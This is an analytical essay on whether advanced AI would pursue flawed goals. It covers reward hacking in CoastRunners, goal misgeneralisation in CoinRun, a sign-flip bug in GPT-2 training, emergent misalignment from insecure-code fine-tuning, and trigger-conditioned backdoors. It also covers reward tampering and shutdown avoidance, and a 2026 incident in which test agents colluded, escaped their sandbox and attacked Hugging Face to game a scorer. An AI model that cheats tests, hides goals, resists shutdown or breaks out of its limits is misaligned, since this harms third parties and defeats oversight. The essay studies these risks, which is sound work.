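The usual reply is that the machine could doubt two things. It could doubt that the drip will produce the brain states it is aiming for, which a sensible machine would check, or it could doubt that it ought to aim for those brain states. The programmers' protest is excellent evidence of what they wanted, but it gives the machine a reason to change its plan only if its goal refers to what they wanted. One reader told Loosemore that he was describing goal infallibility, which a machine could combine with complete humility about its beliefs. People are like this in some respects. Someone who learns why humans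 evolved a taste for sugar doesn't conclude that they were mistaken about liking cake.

So there is no contradiction, at least if the machine's goal is a fixed description of happy brains. Loosemore's argument does work for a machine whose goal is to carry out its makers' intentions. If that machine misreads those intentions, a protest is evidence that would correct it.

Loosemore recounts an older exchange that involves the same confusion. Yudkowsky had imagined engineers who train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and use it to define an AI's goal. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. But the AI could contain two recognisers. The one it uses to understand the world improves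 as it learns, and can easily tell smileys from human faces. The other scores outcomes, and nothing makes it improve. If that one gives both kinds of face the top score, the AI can know the difference and still fill the galaxy with smileys.

Loosemore suggests adding "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains first.

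They seem to have different programs in mind. Suppose approval is a score, and an honest plan would please 80% of the programmers while rewiring them would please them all. Rewiring scores higher. But if approval is a condition that every plan must meet before the AI acts, then rewiring the programmers is itself a plan that needs their approval. The second design is much better, but it can still fail because the AI decides how to describe its plans, and people may approve a bad plan if the description leaves out what is bad about it.

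Loosemore made a stronger argument, both in the paper and elsewhere, that a machine confused enough to choose the dopamine drip would have made similar blunders throughout its development and so never have become powerful. This is convincing for a machine that reasons badly in general, but a flawed goal may not cause any blunders while the machine is weak. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy, which behaved helpfully until it was clever enough to do this with electrodes.

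Loosemore also blamed the scenarios on a type of design that nobody had got to work, in which the AI stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates a score for each possible state of the world. He preferred designs in which a huge number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single badly worded goal can ruin everything. He cited the world's population of about seven billion people as successful examples of this second type. He was right that the first design wasn't the way forward, since today's neural networks look more like the second. But humans are mixed evidence that such systems are safe, because a tyrant usually understands very well what his subjects want but oppresses them anyway.

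### Why the goal has to come first

In 2013, Rob Bensinger, who has worked for MIRI, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. Genies in stories grant wishes badly out of malice or incompetence. Bensinger pointed out that a genie might instead understand exactly what you meant and not care. A system can use its knowledge of your intentions to predict what you will do without those intentions influencing its aims.

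Bensinger argues that the makers can't simply tell the AI to do what they mean, because the version they program can't yet understand that instruction. They program a much simpler system that later improves itself into a superintelligence. This first version needs a cruder stand-in for "what we mean" to tell it what to turn itself into, and if the stand-in is slightly off, so is the result. The finished superintelligence could tell its makers exactly what they should have written, but by then it has no reason to help them rewrite it. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Bostrom similarly says that programmers can't wait until the AI can easily grasp their intentions, because by then it will resist changes to its final values.

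Bensinger also gave reasons to expect that people will learn to build powerful AI before they learn to set its goals. Far more people were working on making AI powerful. An AI with a slightly defective design is also likelier to preserve its intelligence than its benevolence when it modifies itself, because intelligence is useful for nearly any goal and benevolence for very few. And partial success at making an AI intelligent can lead to further success, because a slightly smarter AI can help build the next one, whereas a half-good AI that edits its own values might just as easily make them worse.

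The last of these reasons is the weakest. It treats benevolence as a small target that one either hits or misses, but an AI with mostly decent values would presumably see the danger in editing them and might ask for help. Thorstad's example of a system that slightly overvalues green tea shows that some near misses are harmless. The argument about timing is better, but it assumes, as was natural in 2013, that the AI acquires its goal first and its understanding later.

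### What the world corrects

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, have a more general reason for thinking that an AI's capabilities will improve faster than its goals. If an AI has a false belief about the strength of steel, its bridges fall down. If it has a goal that its makers didn't intend, its bridges still stand and its predictions still come true, so it gets no evidence that anything is wrong. Mistakes in reasoning also tend to affect many subjects. A defect that makes an AI bad at learning biology will probably make it bad at economics too, so developers have many chances to notice it, whereas indifference to human welfare needn't make it worse at either subject.

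This argument isn't decisive, because AI systems don't learn only from physical results such as whether a bridge stands. Developers also reward or penalise what a system does, partly according to whether people approve of it, which is a form of correction for goals. And physical results correct only the beliefs that the system acts on.

Physical tests still correct errors more reliably than human judges do. A bridge that is too weak will fall down however persuasive its designer is. A person who judges an AI's work may be tired or ignorant, or the AI may mislead them, and training then reinforces the faults they missed. As AI becomes more capable, people will probably become easier for it to mislead, while physical tests will remain as reliable as before.

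### A reversed sign

A minor accident at OpenAI shows how a single error can change a system's goal and leave its competence intact. It appears in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), written by Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues. One of their projects was to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from stories in a positive and happy way. Human raters chose the best of four continuations, and a second network learned to predict their judgements. The training then adjusted GPT-2 to make the following score as high as possible:

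*r* − *βK*

Here *r* is the predicted rating, *K* measures how far the model's writing has drifted from the original model's ordinary prose, and *β* sets how heavily to penalize that drift. Without this penalty, the model would move towards meaningless strings of words that happened to get a high predicted rating.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI says this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because it changes the whole score from *r* − *βK* to −*r* + *βK*, which rewards the model both for earning bad ratings and for drifting away from normal language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting, *βK*. The two reversals cancelled out for that term, leaving −*r* − *βK*, so the model learned to write what raters would like least, in fluent English. Because the instructions told raters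 to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

An invented example shows why the text was obscene and not garbled. In theory, the best the training can do is to multiply the original probability of each continuation by *e* to the power *r*/*β*, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The double reversal changes the power to −*r*/*β*. With *β* set to 1, the results look like this:

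| Type of continuation | Rating | Before training | After correct training | After training with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | +2 | 50% | 88% | 0.2% |
| Dull | 0 | 49% | 12% | 1.6% |
| Obscene | −8 | 1% | practically never | 98.2% |
| Gibberish | −4 | one in a billion | practically never | practically never |

Gibberish gets bad ratings too, so the bug makes it more likely. But the original model wrote gibberish so rarely that it remains extremely unlikely, whereas obscene text started at 1%.

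This case refutes the claim that an error bad enough to ruin a system's goal must also ruin its competence. It doesn't show that such errors are common. According to OpenAI, reversing the reward normally produces gibberish, as Pinker and Loosemore would predict, and only an odd coincidence prevented that here. The harm was also trivial, because GPT-2 could only write text.

The accident also bears on Pinker's point about testing. Anyone on the team who had read a few of the outputs would have seen the problem, but they were asleep and found out only when training finished. The raters were presumably reading the outputs all along but had no way to stop the process. The researchers suggest giving them something like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to halt production. So the flaw in the goal lasted all night because of a flaw in the set-up, and a very simple fix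 would have ended it.

Another result from the same project is more worrying, although it involved no bug. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences. They had asked raters to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and they suspect that hurried raters chose copied summaries because these are quick to check. The raters even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person. The reversed sign produced an obviously bad goal, but a goal learned from raters' mistaken judgements will pass any test that relies on those judgements, so asking more of the same raters wouldn't have exposed this flaw.

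### What language models change

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness in a programming language, and ultimately in terms of arithmetic and the contents of the computer's memory. He thought that writing out a complete goal in this way was hopeless. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that this difficulty has mostly gone. A language model learns how people use the word "happiness" from an immense amount of text, and developers can then train it, partly with instructions in plain English, to do what people ask. In one example from the post, a child asks where to find the farm that their dog went to live on, and the model works out that the dog has probably died and suggests asking their parents.

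This counts heavily against the dopamine drip and other scenarios in which an AI takes an instruction absurdly literally. It also undermines Bensinger's argument about timing, because developers no longer have to write the goal before the system can understand it. Language models acquire a good grasp of human intentions before developers train them to act as assistants.

People still dispute whether this is progress on the goal itself. One experiment that the post cites as grounds for optimism also supports Bensinger's original distinction. OpenAI gave a small version of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, further training in following instructions. Raters preferred its answers to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger model almost certainly understood language better but was worse at doing what people wanted, so understanding an intention and acting on it are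 separate in language models too. However, fairly modest extra training got the small model to act on what it understood, which would be surprising if setting a goal were nearly impossible. The post concludes that the problem is tractable but not solved, because models still misbehave unprompted fairly often and users can trick them into ignoring their training.

A participant in the discussion of *The dissolution of AI safety*, another online post, argues that a language model has no lasting inner state in which to store a secret opinion, so if it consistently produces text that reflects human values, it has those values. But a fixed program can behave well in some circumstances and badly in others without remembering anything or holding a secret opinion. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and ran the engine cleanly while they lasted,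 so the test results were misleading about how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot claims to be friendly because its makers trained it repeatedly until it did. They think its friendly conversation is therefore very weak evidence about its goals. Many different goals could produce the same friendly talk, and they believe most of those goals would be fatal to us if a much more powerful AI pursued them hard.

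Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that one could say the same about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but it would be silly to believe this without specific evidence. The three run a company that builds training environments for AI, so they have an interest in the answer, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Its weakness is that we trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison one another, and we have much less experience of this kind with AI.

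Barnett and his co-authors answer that too, arguing that we know how AI systems get their goals and that "you do get what you train for." Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison between training and evolution that MIRI illustrated with the taste for sugar. Soares used it when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope. Barnett and his co-authors think upbringing is a better comparison, because evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. A child brought up in a culture that considers it wicked to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to agree.

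The comparison with evolution is loose. But getting what you train for is reassuring only if you train for what you want. When GPT-2 learned to copy sentences, the researchers got exactly what they had trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, regularly cheated on programming tasks, although it is easy to understand that the user wants working code.

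Barnett and colleagues describe such failures as rare, and as human rather than alien. That may well be true, but the takeover argument requires only a goal that gives human control too little weight, and many people have had such goals. *Alignment is proven tractable* takes the optimists' side but similarly notes that very few humans could be trusted with the responsibilities people already give to language models.

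The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a post about making AI systems accept correction, complains that pessimists treat every badly behaved model as proof of their theory and dismiss every well-behaved one as too stupid to count. The complaint is partly fair, because good behaviour should raise our confidence in a system, by an amount that depends on how likely that behaviour would be if the system's goals were bad. Suppose a well-meaning model behaves well in 99% of tests. If a model with bad goals would behave well in 90%, passing one test multiplies the odds that the model is well-meaning by only 1.1. If a model with bad goals would behave well in only 10%, passing multiplies those odds by almost ten.

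Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assume the first figure, and Barnett and colleagues assume the second. The lower figure is more plausible for a model that is poor at concealment, so good behaviour by a weak model is better evidence than pessimists tend to think. But that evidence is about the weak model, and its more capable successors may be harder to test.

### Whether tests on weaker systems carry over

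In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says people could overcome every difficulty on his list if they had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked. He worries about the first AI able to take over, because people can study weaker systems as much as they want but can't safely test what this one would do with its power.

He has illustrated the worry with invented numbers. In his example, two dozen relevant things change between the last AI too weak to take over and the first one able to. Careful engineers have already seen early signs of twelve of the changes and foresee half of the rest, but the other six take them by surprise. The example shows how experience with weaker systems could be incomplete, but it doesn't establish how many of the six surprises would make a safe system dangerous. Earlier in the same discussion, another researcher had pointed out that a machine built in America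 usually works in Australia, even though a great many things are different there.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be one decisive moment. They expect AI systems to spend time in a position like Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but unable to take over the world. During that time, people could find faults in systems that can sometimes resist correction but are too weak to take over. They point out that successive versions of OpenAI's models have become much easier to control because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares treats the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want) as a question that the two have not settled and perhaps cannot.

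A gradual transition would help most with faults that show up whether or not the AI is strong enough to win, such as the reversed sign. It would help much less with an AI that has a bad goal and knows that its makers will correct any fault they see. That AI would have reason to behave well throughout the transition, so patching visible faults would not change its goal. Pinker's dilemma therefore fails as a proof, but it could still be roughly right in practice if the training that makes AI systems understand people also makes them care about what people want, or if their makers learn to detect when it doesn't.

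## Errors in specifying and training goals, and what they have led to

Pinker's dilemma would matter less if developers could be relied on to notice and fix a wrong goal, but they often get goals wrong. They may reward the wrong thing, or reward the right thing in such a narrow range of circumstances that the system learns something else.

### Two ways to get the wrong goal

*Misspecification*, the gap between the objective people set and the one they intend, can come from a coding error like the reversed sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 project, but usually the code does what its programmers meant it to do. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, describes an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI used the game score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by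 getting closer to the finish. OpenAI assumed that an agent seeking a high score would also race. Instead, the agent went round in circles in one place, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, and scored more than it could have by racing. This is reward hacking, because the agent did well on the measure without doing the task.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even if the objective is correct. In another video game, CoinRun, the player moves through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right anyway. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour during training, and the agent had learned the wrong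 one.

Some failures to generalise are flaws in a system's capability rather than its goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) mentions programs that learn to recognise insects from natural photographs and then fail when the background is unusual, because they have learned to associate insects with foliage. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had a goal flaw, since it still jumped over obstacles well but used this skill to reach the wrong place.

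Maier and colleagues argue that a trained network never meets its objective exactly, however well people specify that objective. The network may be too small to represent the best solution, its training examples are limited and often unrepresentative, and training stops before it finds the best settings. They infer that developers can't avoid some gap between what they intend and what they get, and that strong enough optimisation would plausibly turn this gap into a disaster. They want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI because nobody can say in advance how much optimisation is dangerous.

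Some gap is surely unavoidable, but many of these gaps are harmless. A network slightly too small to play perfect chess will play slightly worse chess, but it won't pursue a different goal. Maier and colleagues themselves say that only the limited examples change the objective the network is actually learning.

### Why skill can make a bad measure worse

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that if a goal leaves out variables that matter to people, a system that optimises the goal is likely to push those variables to extreme values. The machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna repeats this warning in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). She gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no value assigned to speed limits or pedestrians.

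This depends on the optimiser's skill, as an example shows. Suppose a hospital has 10 units of staff time to split between treating patients quickly (*x*) and treating them carefully (*y*). The true value of a split is √*x* + √*y*, so the first few units spent on each add the most, but the managers measure only speed.

| | Speed (*x*) | Care (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
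| After a weak optimiser has raised *x* | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| After a strong optimiser has raised *x* | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The hospital loses about 0.5% of the true value with the weak optimiser and 29% with the strong one. Both use the same faulty measure, so the difference comes entirely from how well they maximise it. If a bug stopped the strong optimiser at 6 and 4, fixing the bug would harm the patients.

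The measure can also look good at first. If the hospital starts with 1 unit for speed and 9 for care, the true value is 4. Moving staff towards speed raises the true value to 4.47 at 5 units each, and then it begins to fall. Managers who checked the results early would conclude that they had chosen a sensible measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but resources are limited. People give a robot a measure that covers only some of these attributes, and the robot improves the world by that measure for as long as it can. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and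 engagement in the measure. The website's true value, which depends on all four attributes, rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the designers choose, the website eventually becomes worse than it was at the start.

The hospital's loss is limited, because care can't fall below zero. A loss can be unlimited only if a neglected attribute can fall without limit and gains in the measured attributes eventually fail to make up for the decline.

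For example, suppose care could go below zero because staff were actively harming patients. Each unit below zero would free one more unit for speed but take one unit off the true value. Because extra speed is worth less and less, the true value would keep falling. It would be −5.5 with speed at 20 and care at −10, and −89.5 with speed at 110 and care at −100. If every unit of speed were instead worth 2, however much the hospital already had, the true value would keep rising and the faulty measure would do no lasting damage.

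"No floor" is an idealisation, because a real hospital would run out of patients to harm. In practice, it matters how low the floor is, since human extinction would also count as a floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to keep the loss small. If the robot leaves every neglected attribute unchanged, any gain on the measure is a real gain. This is hard because it means telling the robot not to affect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

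People can also keep revising the measure. In the hospital that started at 1 and 9, managers could reward speed until they reached 5 and 5, and then stop. With more attributes, they can keep switching to whichever ones matter most at the time. This reliably improves things if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

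A robot that works too fast for its reviewers could do great harm between reviews. But to take lasting control, it would have to stop the reviews, and this model includes no reason for it to do so. The takeover argument therefore needs a separate reason, usually instrumental convergence.

### How much a safe goal would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger claim that almost any fixed goal that concerns only outcomes will lead to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually fear from faulty software. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller just falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursued a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve that goal.

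They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages rare and for having the software pass regular safety simulations. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent would probably have failed to get any change accepted, but this one has created a serious risk of an enormous blackout, which could be a catastrophe but wouldn't be a takeover.

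Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's wishes a safe goal must contain. In a simplified version, a fraction *q* of outcomes are safe, any particular outcome has a probability *a* of being achievable, and we want the agent to bring about a safe outcome with probability *s*. The goal must then contain at least this many bits of information:

(1/*a*) × [*s* log₂(*s*/*q*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*))]

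The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. But that outcome may be impossible, so the goal must also identify many alternatives, which is why the formula divides by *a*. If one outcome in a million is safe, one in a million is achievable, and we want safety 90% of the time, the minimum is about 17.5 million bits, or roughly 2 megabytes.

That is less data than a few phone photographs take up. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They treat an outcome as the whole series of things the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to describe, and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. So whether the requirement is impossible to meet depends on fractions that nobody has measured.

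It also depends on how much the agent can generalise. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, as is also true of the desires of Gallow's imaginary agent, Sia. Such an agent could learn that poisoning a reservoir is bad and still have no idea whether poisoning a river is. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value, and argue that this is unlikely to help enough. But the agent still can't infer anything about one group from another. People generalise much better than this, and language models seem to as well.

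Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information designers can supply about people's wishes, there is a measure that does better than an uninformed policy, provided that the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for drifting from an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But this also limits how useful the system can become.

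These models explain how a faulty goal might lead to disaster, but not why it would lead an AI to seek power. One possible reason, given in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), is that a measure may reward something useful for reaching a goal as if it were valuable in itself. In the paper's main example, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the real goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state with no comparable reward. The faulty measure also gives the agent a twentieth of that large reward for each moment it spends at a stepping stone toward the goal.

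Suppose the agent can reach the real goal once every 100 days and earns 100 points each time, which averages 1 point a day. Staying at the stepping stone earns 5 points a day, so the agent never leaves. If the stepping stone were money or influence, the agent would keep accumulating it without using it for what people wanted.

In this way, a small mistake could lead fairly directly to power-seeking. But this happens only if the agent rarely reaches the goal and can stay at the stepping stone indefinitely, and the theorem concerns a deliberately simple example.

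### When a narrow flaw spreads

Researchers have also found, in experiments on language models, a type of failure that doesn't fit these theories well. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks. Every sample answer contained an undisclosed security hole. As one would expect, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

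The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave surprising answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Another language model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers filtered out incoherent ones.

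The insecure code wasn't enough to cause this by itself. *Emergent Misalignment*, the first paper on the effect, published in 2025, reports that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models with extra training on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models that learned to comply with harmful requests.

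Betley and colleagues therefore think the model responds to the intention behind the training examples. We might reason the same way about a person. A locksmith who secretly sells customers faulty locks is probably dishonest in other ways too, but one who hands out faulty locks in a class on burglary prevention probably isn't.

The effect doesn't require training on code either. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue thousands of number sequences, many of which then included numbers such as 666 and 911. They removed the instruction and trained the model further on the sequences. It then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions were formatted like the training examples.

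Models trained to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger became misaligned only when the trigger was present. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong, just as laboratory tests missed the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars.

The effect is fairly easy to reduce, at least when developers know about it. Betley and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that it appeared only if at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Further training on a few harmless examples also reduced it considerably, even when those examples came from a different field. Other researchers have identified patterns of activity inside the network that accompany misaligned answers, and can weaken the effect by suppressing them. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping the training early would work,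 judging by how the effect developed during training.

These experiments complicate the claim by Barnett and his co-authors that you get what you train for. The researchers got the insecure code they trained for, but also a lot of behavior they hadn't trained for or expected. The higher rates in more capable models also count against the hope that such flaws naturally fade as models improve.

It is less clear that the models acquired a new goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and they warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Graham and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code gave contradictory accounts of itself, which is also evidence against a new goal. A model that recommends enslaving humanity in one answer and is pleasant in the next four could harm someone who took its advice,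 but it would be bad at carrying out a secret plan because it reveals its bad intentions to anyone who asks.

### Cheating during ordinary training

Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on thousands of hidden security holes. But they may accidentally reward similar behaviour, because a model that cheats on a programming test without being caught earns the same reward as one that solves the problem.

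This has become a practical problem for people who measure AI. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. Marklund and colleagues mention other recent reports of agents that modified the tests meant to check their code. METR's estimates don't measure how often models cheat, and any such rate would depend on how tempting the testers had made it to cheat.

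Most known examples of reward hacking are benign, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. If a model rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, the harm is usually limited to that program. The cheating would matter more if it made the model worse in other ways.

There is some evidence that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained language models to exploit flawed measures on harmless tasks, and reported in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) that the models became misaligned more generally. As with the insecure code, the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often this happens when a model discovers the cheats for itself. The security class example suggests that this wider misbehaviour may also depend on whether the model treats the cheating as forbidden. If so, developers might limit it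 by making clear during training which shortcuts they permit, although this wouldn't stop the cheating itself.

### Why not just tamper with the reward?

Some people think faulty rewards are self-limiting. A clever enough system whose goal is a high reward can set the reward recorded in its computer to the maximum and do nothing else, so it needn't cheat on tests or take over the world. Omohundro's chess robot, which could raise its win counter without playing, seems to be an example.

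Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an ideal reasoner with a "delusion box" that let it change its own inputs in any way. An agent that maximised reward would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward. Ring and Orseau also assumed that the agent's program was part of the world, so other things could alter it. Under conditions they considered reasonable, the agent would then behave exactly like one whose only task was to survive, because its reward would stay at the maximum only while its program was intact.

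How much the agent would do to survive depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets 1 point a day until someone switches it off, and the chance of this is 1% a day, so it can expect 100 points in total. If it could reduce the chance to 0.1%, perhaps by disabling the switch, it could expect 1,000. But if it cared only half as much about each day as about the day before, reducing the chance would raise the value of its future by less than 1%, from 1.98 to 2.00, so it might well leave the switch alone.

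Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a related argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the reward depending on the state of the world or on whatever number the camera reads.

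An agent could test whether its reward depends on what the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with the number 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the agent has learned that it should control what the camera sees. It then has a reason to keep people away from the paper, and it could always use more energy and resources to make an interruption less likely.

The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for its reward, plans rationally when it is uncertain, loses little by running the experiment, and has no strong inbuilt bias towards the explanation its makers intended. It also assumes that the agent has some way to gain control of its reward and can beat people who try to stop it. These assumptions include much of the competence and rationality that critics of the takeover argument doubt. However, anyone who says that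 a clever system would tamper with its reward has already granted some of them.

Both sides also assume that the system wants reward, which training doesn't guarantee. Maier and colleagues criticise textbooks for describing training by reward as if it produced agents whose goal is to maximise reward. The CoinRun agent got its reward from the coin but headed for the end of the level. A more intelligent system with a goal like that would have no particular reason to tamper with its reward, so it wouldn't fall into the harmless idleness that the objection predicts, and Cohen and colleagues' argument wouldn't apply to it.

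### From present failures to future ones

Dung, a philosopher, argues that existing failures are a reason to expect worse ones. His examples are the boat race and ChatGPT as of January 2023, when it could still give 47 as larger than 64. He first has to show that these systems had the wrong goals and weren't merely incompetent. He points out that racing normally is easier than finding the exact circle that scores the most points, so a less capable agent might have missed the circle and raced as intended. Language models often do better after a small change to the question, which suggests that they already had the necessary knowledge.

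He infers from these cases that misalignment is hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect and often hard to fix. It can arise under very different training methods, and developers should expect some degree of it unless they work to prevent it. The boat's behaviour was obviously wrong, but if the game's designers had laid out the targets differently, the highest-scoring strategy might have been to finish the race slowly, which would have looked like a lack of skill.

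Dung expects all this to get harder as systems become more capable, because the systems will find loopholes people haven't thought of and people will be less able to judge their work. A system that understood how its makers trained and tested it might also hide its goals or resist correction. Developers could then no longer rely on noticing a failure and trying again.

He raises two doubts himself. Misaligned systems tend to be less useful, so companies have a reason not to deploy them. Greater capability can also help, because a model that learned more from its raters' judgements would give fewer answers they dislike. Both are good points when people can see the fault, but they don't apply to a system that behaves well because it is waiting for an opportunity, or to one that has learned to exploit its raters' mistakes.

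A more serious objection is that a system can have a goal in Dung's sense without making any long-term plans. He says that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. This is a reasonable way to use the word. By this standard, the boat had the goal of scoring points, and ChatGPT had the mixed goal of predicting text and pleasing its raters. But while the boat circled for points, it didn't try to prevent OpenAI from restarting the game.

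So even if most new systems are misaligned in Dung's sense, it doesn't follow that most would resist correction if they became more capable, because some of their goals might be harmless. To argue that wrong goals would lead to a struggle for control, Dung relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which he explains but says he will not evaluate.

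## Failures in 2026 that let AI agents reach real systems

The boat that circled for points could do no damage outside its game. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each found that AI agents taking security tests had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real companies or people. Investigators have found no sign that any of these agents planned to take control from humanity. The incidents do show that agents can act against real targets even when they are far from ideal reasoners and run in environments full of mistakes.

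### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

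The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

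METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test turned the package service into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

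It began with tasks that nobody could do, because some of the weaknesses in ExploitGym can't be turned into an attack. The test's designers hadn't intended this. OpenAI says in its own technical report, also from August 2026, that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

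Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they hoped to find records of earlier tests there. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many agents were already confident that their task had no solution.

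The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had got the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the effort did nothing to improve their scores.

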